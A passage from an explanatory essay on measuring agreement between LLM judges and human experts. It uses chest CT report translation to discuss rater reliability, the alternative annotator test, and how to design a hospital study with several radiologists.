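The radiologists' overall-quality ratings had a correlation of about 0.02, which puts the ceiling for a perfect judge at roughly 0.15. GPT-5's published QWK values correspond to correlations of 0.14 with Radiologist 1 and 0.12 with Radiologist 2, close to that ceiling. But with 150 reports, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, so these figures are also compatible with a judge barely better than chance and aren't evidence that GPT-5 was a good one. The ceiling is also uncertain, because the radiologists' true correlation could be as high as 0.18, which would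 raise the ceiling to 0.43.

Raters can agree much more closely when the task is clearer. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 LLM responses, and their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. A perfect judge could reach a correlation of 0.98 with any one of them, so a judge that disagrees with these raters is almost certainly wrong.

A single overall correlation can also hide where a judge goes wrong. *Beyond correlation* (2024) recommends accounting for uncertainty in the human ratings, and it analyses items separately according to how much the raters disagreed. A judge that differs from experts who all agree has a more serious problem than one that differs from experts who are split.

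### Comparing the judge with a second expert

Since the ceiling is hard to estimate, a simpler approach is to measure how well the judge agrees with an expert and, in the same way, how well another expert agrees with that expert. If both figures are 0.3, the judge is doing as well as a person. The judge's figure is hard to interpret without the other one. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found that judges matched medical experts on 66% to 96% of items in 13 studies, with a median of 83%. Matching at least one expert is easier when experts disagree more. In one study, a judge matched at least one expert on 83% of items but the majority of experts on only 51%.

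People who labelled texts in 14 published studies agreed to very different degrees, which makes those studies a useful test. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the labelling with LLMs and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

| | Agreement between people | Agreement between LLMs and people |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks where people agreed more | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
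| Seven tasks where people agreed less | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The ranges leave out Mistral-7B, the oldest model, which did worse. On the harder tasks, the LLMs agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, as attenuation would predict if the LLMs' ratings were less noisy than the people's.

Popov and colleagues made the same comparison for translation errors. They used two experts' marks as the reference and scored a third expert and every LLM judge against them in the same way. In their best judge, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each mark the errors in a translation, and Claude then merges the three lists.

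| Agreement with the reference experts | Third expert | Best LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' errors found | 46.8% | 60.3% |
| Marks that matched an expert's | 44.3% | 45.8% |
| F1 | 45.5% | 52.1% |
| Experts' major errors found | 65.3% | 82.0% |
| Same preference, by error scores | 75.3% | 69.3% |
| Same preference, by accuracy scores | 67.3% | 67.7% |
| Same preference, by fluency scores | 70.0% | 73.7% |

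The judge found more of the experts' errors than another expert did, and the share of its marks that matched no expert's was no larger. It did worse, by six percentage points, at using error scores to choose the better of two translations. With 300 pairs, the judge's and the expert's percentages each have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the gap is probably real but could be mostly chance. A judge can do better on one measure and worse on the other because choosing the better translation depends on how serious each error is and how the errors add up, as well as on finding them.

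Popov and colleagues tried many combinations of prompts, examples and models on the same translations, so their best result probably somewhat overstates the judge's performance. They also tested the judge on five other language pairs, where they could compare it with only one second human rater. The judge's F1 was higher than the rater's for English–German (39.7 against 35.7), Chinese–English (49.9 against 42.9) and Czech–German (30.4 against 27.2), but lower for English–Italian (18.2 against 22.6) and slightly lower for English–Chinese.

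With the same instructions, GPT-5.4 by itself reached an F1 of 48.7, while DeepSeek-V3.2 reached only 24.6. DeepSeek flagged more than twice as many errors per translation as the experts did, and only 17% of those errors matched one the experts had marked. Its preferences matched the experts' in 53% to 54% of cases, which is close to chance. These results are for English–Russian texts, but they are further reason to doubt DeepSeek as a judge of chest CT translations.

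The two figures need to be calculated in the same way for the comparison to be fair. In *MATRI*, a study of a maternal-health chatbot in India, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared an LLM judge with three maternal-health experts on 59 answers:

| | QWK, judge and experts | QWK, two experts | Average distance, judge and experts | Average distance, one expert and the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
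| Correctness | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Communication quality | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Localization | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The distances, in points on a scale from 1 to 3, are almost the same for the judge as for the experts on all three criteria. Jha and colleagues conclude that the judge's disagreements were usually small. QWK is less favorable, especially for correctness. When scores bunch together, the average distance can be small even though QWK is low, as with raw agreement and kappa.

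The QWK comparison also slightly favoured the judge. Jha and colleagues compared the judge with the average of all the experts who had rated an answer, but compared the experts with each other one pair at a time. An average is less noisy than a single expert's rating, so a judge as good as an expert should have reached a higher QWK than two experts do with each other. The judge's QWK was lower, but each pair of experts had only 8 to 39 answers in common, too few for precise figures.

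An earlier version of the judge had matched the experts only 68.3% of the time. It penalised answers that admitted uncertainty and marked guidance specific to India as wrong. Agreement improved substantially after Jha and colleagues gave it the guideline passages behind each answer and told it to check claims against them instead of its own knowledge. The judges in the chest CT study had no comparable reference for Japanese reporting conventions.

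Automatic judges often agree with each other more than people do, but that is not evidence that they are right. Burkert and colleagues had three LLM judges and three linguists score the same 300 results, and alpha was 0.82 among the judges and 0.69 among the linguists. Part of this gap is due to the sampling, because the sample had been balanced by the judges' own scores. In the chest CT study, three judges that agreed on most reports all missed the same reversed thyroid term.

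### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison with a second expert into a statistical test. It needs at least three people who have all rated the same 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, work out how well the left-out rater matches the remaining raters, and how well the judge does.
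2. Count the share of items on which the judge matches them at least as well as the left-out rater, and the share on which the left-out rater matches them at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, because a judge is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues used an allowance of 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers.
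4. Repeat for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Suppose three translators compare two translations, and two choose A while the third chooses B. The automatic judge chooses A. If the third translator is left out, the judge matches both of the others and the third translator matches neither, so the judge does better. If the first is left out, the other two disagree. The judge and the first translator each match one of them, so the item is a tie.

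Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs on ten sets of ratings. At least one LLM passed on nine of the sets with some form of prompting. The exception was a task much like the radiologists', in which three experts compared two chatbot conversations.

The test can't be used with only two raters, as the chest CT ratings show. The program that always chooses the LLM's version, without reading any reports, would match Radiologist 1 on 51% of the overall-quality ratings, while Radiologist 2 matched Radiologist 1 on only 31%. The program therefore wins against Radiologist 2 even with no allowance for cost, and one win out of two is enough to pass.

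More raters don't solve the problem if the raters barely agree. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the test that doesn't need the same people to rate every item. This version replaces one of three human ratings of each item with the judge's and checks that disagreement, measured as one minus alpha, doesn't rise by more than a tenth. In simulations, a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when the human raters' alpha was below 0.1, but never when it was above. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when the human raters' alpha is at least 0.2, and the radiologists' agreement was below 0.06 on every criterion.

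When people agree, the test seems to work well. One of the 20 datasets in *AltRA-Test* consists of small photographs that people had sorted into categories, and its correct labels are known. On this dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But the test can't detect errors that the judge and the people share.

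### Judges tuned to one expert

Developers often adjust an LLM judge until it matches a particular expert, by rewriting its instructions or showing it examples of that expert's ratings. The judge's agreement with that expert then comes partly from reproducing the expert's personal preferences, as well as the standards all experts share, so it can even exceed the ceiling on agreement.

A judge tuned to match Radiologist 1's ratings could improve its agreement by leaning towards the LLM's translations, and one tuned to match Radiologist 2's could do so by leaning against them. Testing the judge on new ratings from the same radiologist would not reveal the problem, because the judge would match those too. Using the tuned judge to rate thousands of reports could then give a precise estimate, but only of one radiologist's preference.

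Recent work shows that models can learn an individual's way of rating. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) uses examples from one evaluator to simulate that evaluator's preferences. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trained models to imitate individual annotators, then asked another LLM which of four people each imitation was based on. On one dataset, the LLM was right only moderately more often than chance, partly because the four people often discussed the same evidence. On another, individual habits of scoring and explanation were easier to recognise.

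Untuned judges also match some groups of people better than others. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared three LLM judges with crowd workers and experts who rated the same pairs of responses. All three judges agreed more with the crowd's majority than with the experts'. When the two majorities differed, one judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sided with the crowd 46% of the time and with the experts 34%. Whether a judge "agrees with humans" therefore depends partly on which humans rated the responses. The gap between crowd and experts was smaller for more consistent judges, and some choices about how to measure agreement mattered more than the choice of group.

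Omar and colleagues found the same kind of gap between groups of raters. On chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety, four LLMs passed the test when all the raters were pooled. When the LLMs had to pass separately in each of 13 demographic groups, only one LLM did, and the other three failed among Latinx raters.

For translation, the most relevant evidence comes from Popov and colleagues, who showed their judges annotated examples. GPT-5.2 reached an F1 of 39.3 against the experts with no examples, and averaged 38.8 with examples that a single expert had annotated. Only examples that several experts had annotated and agreed on gave a consistent improvement, and two of them, chosen to cover the main types of error, raised F1 to 44.8. This fits the idea that a judge picks up one expert's habits, which don't help it match others. But the examples the experts agreed on may also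 have been more thorough, since several people had checked them. A direct test would be to tune a separate judge to each of two experts who disagree, such as the two radiologists, and see whether the judges reach opposite conclusions about the same translations.

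## Designing a study that does not rest on one rater's preferences

Suppose a Japanese hospital uses an LLM to translate English chest CT reports and pays radiologists to edit the results. It has 150 reports in both edited and unedited versions, and it wants to know whether it could use the translations unedited. Before rating starts, the hospital has to make several choices that affect how much the answer depends on who the raters are.

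### The question

The hospital needs to know whether the LLM's translations contain more errors that could mislead a doctor than the edited ones do, and whether radiologists find them acceptable to read. It doesn't need to show that they are better. Raters can check errors against the English, but acceptability depends partly on taste. The errors should be the main result, because saving editing time might justify a clumsier style but not a mistranslated description of a tumour.

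It also has to define a serious error in advance. Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, had drug-safety experts check 210 reports of suspected side effects that an LLM had translated from Japanese into English. Their correctness scale ran from 5 to 1, according to how far the mistakes affected a reader's interpretation. Mistakes clearly affected it in 32 reports and might have affected it in another 91. The share of seriously wrong translations is therefore 15% or 59%, depending on where the line falls. (The model was small and far weaker than current ones.)

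The raters should also look for errors in the edited versions. In the same study, bilingual experts judged that a contractor's existing translations captured the meaning of the Japanese in only 125 of the 210 reports.

### The unit, the scale and ties

The unit should be the whole report, because doctors act on whole reports and contradictions between sentences show only in the full text. If the LLM mistranslates a term, the same error may appear several times in a report, so the hospital should count reports with at least one serious error instead of adding up errors.

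Raters should also record whether each error omits information or distorts it, because a distortion can leave the listener with wrong information and no warning. Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, compared five commercial speech-interpreting systems with 26 human interpreters, working from English into Chinese. On part of a prepared speech, the best system had a weighted error count of 7.0, compared with an average of 6.0 for the eight best humans. But the system made four major errors of meaning, against an average of 1.2 for the humans, who mostly left out minor details.

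Each radiologist could compare the acceptability of the two versions on a five-point scale, from "edited version much better" to "LLM's version much better", with "equivalent" in the middle. The instructions should define a tie, for example as a pair where the radiologist would sign either version unchanged. Without such a rule, raters may use different thresholds for a tie, as the two radiologists in the chest CT study seem to have done.

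### Who rates, and how many

The raters should be radiologists who read reports like these, had no part in editing them, and don't know which version is which. In *MonteRET* (2026), for example, four radiology residents rated machine-written CT reports in random order without knowing which system had produced them. Raters who don't work for the research team are better still. Ding's study had two raters, one of them Ding, and both knew some of the interpreters, which Ding lists as a limitation.

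The number of raters depends on what the hospital wants to measure. Rearranging the formula for the reliability of an average rating, known as the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the number needed:

n = R × (1 − r) ÷ (r × (1 − R))

Here r is the reliability of one rater and R is the target reliability of the average rating. When R is 0.8, the formula simplifies to n = 4 × (1 − r) ÷ r.

| Reliability of one rater | Raters needed for an average with reliability 0.8 | Ratings for 150 reports |
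|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 600 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 1,800 |
| 0.05 | 76 | 11,400 |

Four raters are feasible and twelve might be, but needing 76 is a sign that the hospital is asking the wrong question. When one rater's reliability is 0.05, the standard deviation of personal taste and noise is more than four times that of the real differences between reports. With 76 radiologists, the hospital could reliably rank the reports by how much better the LLM's version was, but the differences would be too small for any one reader to notice. The hospital also doesn't need that ranking, because it has to make one decision about all its reports. For that, it needs the average preference and the number of serious errors.

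### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test can show that the LLM's translations are good enough, because it starts by assuming that the difference is too large to accept, and the data have to rule that out. An ordinary significance test can't show this because it assumes the two versions are equal, and a study too small to find a difference leaves that assumption standing.

Before the study, the hospital chooses the largest difference it would accept, called the margin. Otherwise, it could widen the margin until the LLM passed. The versions count as equivalent if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. The hospital wouldn't mind if the LLM's version turned out better, so it can use a non-inferiority test, which checks only the lower end of the interval.

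Suppose the hospital accepts a net preference as low as −0.20, or 20 percentage points in favor of the edited version. The chest CT study's average of +0.02 is above that margin, but with only two raters, the one-sided 95% lower limit is about −1.29, far below it.

The first few added raters reduce uncertainty the most. Gladkoff, Han and Nenadic (2023), in *Student's t-Distribution*, recommend that distribution for translation evaluations with very few judgments because its intervals widen as the number of judgments falls. With two raters, a 95% confidence interval extends 9 standard deviations of the raters' results on either side of their average. With three raters it extends 2.5, and with ten it extends 0.7.

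The table applies this to a design in which three radiologists rate each report, so the total is always 450 ratings. It uses the variation estimated from the two radiologists and assumes that the raters' average comes out at exactly zero.

| Radiologists | Reports each | Lower limit for the net preference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 | −0.49 |
| 5 | 90 | −0.28 |
| 10 | 45 | −0.18 |
| 15 | 30 | −0.15 |

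Only the last two designs could pass with a margin of 0.20. If radiologists in general have no preference, the hospital would have about a three-in-four chance of showing it with fifteen raters. The margin is also generous, since it includes Radiologist 2's leaning of −0.19. A margin of 0.10 would require about 70 radiologists.

These figures rest on a rough estimate from two people's ratings. If radiologists' preferences vary by the smallest amount consistent with those ratings, five raters would be enough for the wider margin. The hospital could also have all its own radiologists do the rating and draw conclusions only about them.

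Measuring preferences takes more raters, because adding reports can't average out a rater's personal leaning. For serious errors, the number of reports matters more. If five of 150 reports have a serious error only in the LLM's version and five only in the edited one, the hospital could rule out an increase of more than about 3.5 seriously wrong reports per hundred. With 1,000 reports and the same error rates, it could rule out an increase of more than about 1.3 per hundred. So it may need to check many more than 150 reports for errors, even if 150 are enough to measure preferences.

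### Overlap and repeated reports

Having three radiologists read each report also helps catch errors. If three raters each caught 65% of the major errors, as Popov and colleagues' translators did, together they would catch 96%, provided their misses were unrelated. The real figure would be lower, because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

The hospital should vary which radiologists rate the same report. Fifteen raters form 105 possible pairs, and with 450 ratings, three per report, each pair could share about four reports. That is too few to compare any two people, but all the pairs together give a good estimate of how well radiologists agree. If the same three always worked together, the hospital couldn't tell whether unusual ratings came from the reports or the raters.

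Each radiologist should also rate five of their reports a second time, a few weeks later, with the two versions in the opposite order. That gives 75 repeats. If radiologists repeat 80% of their choices, the margin of error for the group is about nine percentage points, but five repeats are too few to show much about any one radiologist.

At 14 minutes per translation, the median for Popov and colleagues' experts, each radiologist would need about 16 hours.

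### A pilot round and its limits

Before the main study, the raters should try out the instructions on other reports, compare their ratings and clarify any rules they understood differently. This process, called calibration, can reduce differences in severity and missed errors, but high agreement in a small pilot proves little.

Ding's two raters each had more than 15 years' experience in conference interpreting. They agreed on the error categories and what counted as a major error, then separately rated five human performances. The intraclass correlation (ICC) looked excellent for both accuracy of meaning (0.970, 95% interval 0.741 to 0.997) and the quality of the Chinese (0.926, 95% interval 0.270 to 0.992), but the intervals were wide. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the study would need only one rater for the quality of the Chinese if the true value were 0.926, but 11 if it were 0.270.

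The two experts then scored everything else together and settled disagreements by discussion. The five performances are therefore the only evidence of how well they agreed when scoring independently, and none of them came from a machine. Ding acknowledges that the check was small and cites Koo and Li's recommendation of at least 30 samples and three raters where possible.

Raters agree more easily when the reports in a pilot vary widely in quality. Ding's interpreters, for example, included students and professionals with up to 20 years' experience. The hospital should therefore draw its pilot reports at random from the same source as the other 150. Even with 30 reports, a QWK near zero would have an interval of about 0.3 either side, so a pilot of that size can reveal vague instructions but can't show that the raters are reliable.

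After discussing the first set, the raters should rate a second set separately. If they now agree about serious errors, the instructions were unclear. If they still prefer different versions, they probably have different tastes, and the hospital should measure those differences instead of trying to remove them through training.

### Consensus, adjudication and separate models

Three raters will disagree about some reports, and the hospital can handle this in three ways.

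Raters can reach a consensus by discussing each disagreement until they agree, as Ding's raters did. This works well for errors, because one rater can point out ones that another missed. But, as with the Galen translations, the agreed ratings don't show the original disagreement unless the raters record their own ratings before the discussion.

In **adjudication**, a further expert decides wherever the raters disagree. In Hakim and colleagues' study, two experts reviewed each translation separately, and the rating software sent any disagreement to an independent senior expert. Adjudication keeps the original ratings and adds little work when disagreements are rare. However, an error that both reviewers miss never reaches the senior expert.

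Adjudication is a poor way to settle preferences. Yamagishi and colleagues list the lack of a third rater as a limitation because it prevented adjudication. But their two radiologists gave different ratings for overall quality in 103 of the 150 reports, so a third radiologist would have decided 69% of the results, and the study would again have depended mostly on one person's preferences.

**Modelling each rater.** The hospital keeps every rating and uses a statistical model to separate the average preference from each rater's leaning, differences between reports, and other sources of variation.

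The method combines the ratings without letting any rater overrule another. It produces an average, with an interval that accounts for the choice of raters, and an estimate of how much raters' preferences vary. Two raters are too few to estimate that variation.

The hospital should therefore use an adjudicator for serious errors and a statistical model for the raters' preferences. It should send every marked error to the adjudicator, even if only one rater marked it. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed each report, and two or more agreed on a correction in only 14.6% of the original reports and 20.0% of the AI-generated ones. Requiring two raters to mark the same error could discard many real errors.

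### Procedures that already require several people

Medicine has a long-established way to keep one person's style out of a translation. Clinical trials often ask patients in many countries to fill in the same questionnaire about their health and then pool the answers, so every language version has to ask the same thing. Wild, Grove and colleagues (2005), in *Principles of Good Practice for the Translation and Cultural Adaptation Process*, reviewed 12 sets of guidelines for ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research, and combined them into a ten-step procedure. Its core steps are:

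1. At least two translators separately translate the questionnaire. The risk of using only one is a translation with "too much of one person's own style of writing".
2. The translators and a project manager compare the versions and merge them into one.
3. Another translator, who has never seen the original, translates the merged version back into the original language.
4. The project manager and a consultant in the target country compare this back-translation with the original and correct any differences in meaning.
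5. Five to eight people like the intended patients try out the questionnaire and explain how they understand it.

A final report records every wording decision. *Principles of good practice for translation of electronic clinical outcome assessments* (Shalhoub, Turner and colleagues, 2025) makes recommendations for electronic questionnaires.

These steps produce a translation but don't measure its quality. In *The Translation and Cultural Adaptation of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures*, McKenna objects that the procedure collects organisations' opinions without scientific evidence and lacks a meaningful test of the result. Wild and colleagues themselves note that little published research shows any one approach to be superior.

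The hospital could still use the last step by asking a few doctors to read the LLM's translation and state the findings in their own words, then comparing their answers with the English. This tests whether readers understand the report, and the result doesn't depend on which version a radiologist prefers.

Commercial translation relies on a second person instead. ISO 17100, the international standard for translation services, has separate clauses for the translator's own check, revision and review (ISO, *Translation services*, 2015, contents). According to *ISO standards and working processes at the United Nations language services* (Barros, 2017), someone other than the translator must revise the translation by comparing it with the source and correcting it, and the process can repeat until the reviser and the company are satisfied. Review, in which a specialist in the subject assesses the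 translation, is optional.

Requiring a second person to revise translations is demanding in practice. Barros, a senior reviser at the UN, found that in the UN's New York language services, a second person revised only junior translators' work. For the three certified companies that answered her questions, compulsory revision was one of the hardest changes to make.

The standard doesn't cover machine translation that people then edit, and ISO is preparing a new edition. ATC, a British association of translation companies, expects debate about whether editing a machine's output counts as revising it or as producing an unrevised first translation. The same question applies to the hospital. If its radiologists' editing counts as revision, dropping that step removes the only check by a second reader.

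A reviser protects patients from a translator's mistakes but has preferences too, and a revised text doesn't show which changes corrected errors and which only reflected the reviser's preferences. A hospital that follows the standard would have safer reports but no evidence about which translation system to use.

### What to publish

A report on the hospital's study should print these results:

| What to print | What it lets a reader detect |
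|---|---|
| Table of paired ratings | Whether raters contradicted each other or were one step apart, and whether they agreed on ties or on a better version. Readers can also calculate any other agreement statistic from it. |
| Each rater's distribution | Opposite leanings, a rater who hardly ever uses ties, or one category so common that it pushes kappa down |
| Raw agreement | Whether a low kappa reflects real disagreement or only a common category |
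| QWK with its interval | Whether raters responded to the same differences between reports, and whether there were enough reports to tell |
| Main result for each rater | Whether the conclusion depends on who did the rating |

If there are more than two raters, the paired table can combine every pair of raters who rated the same report. The hospital should also publish a file with one line per rating, listing the report, an anonymous rater code and the choice, so that others can fit their own models.

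Some recent studies already report several agreement statistics together. *TransXplainRRG* (2026) gives raw agreement, kappa and weighted kappa for two radiologists who assessed machine-written chest X-ray reports. When they graded errors in the abnormal findings, they agreed on 79% of cases, but kappa was lower because most cases had no errors. When they judged safety, both gave the same rating to every case, so kappa was undefined. Without the raw agreement, a reader could mistake the lower kappa for disagreement and could not tell from the undefined kappa that the radiologists had agreed.

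Yamagishi and colleagues printed nearly everything on the list, including a separate result for each radiologist, but left out the interval for QWK.
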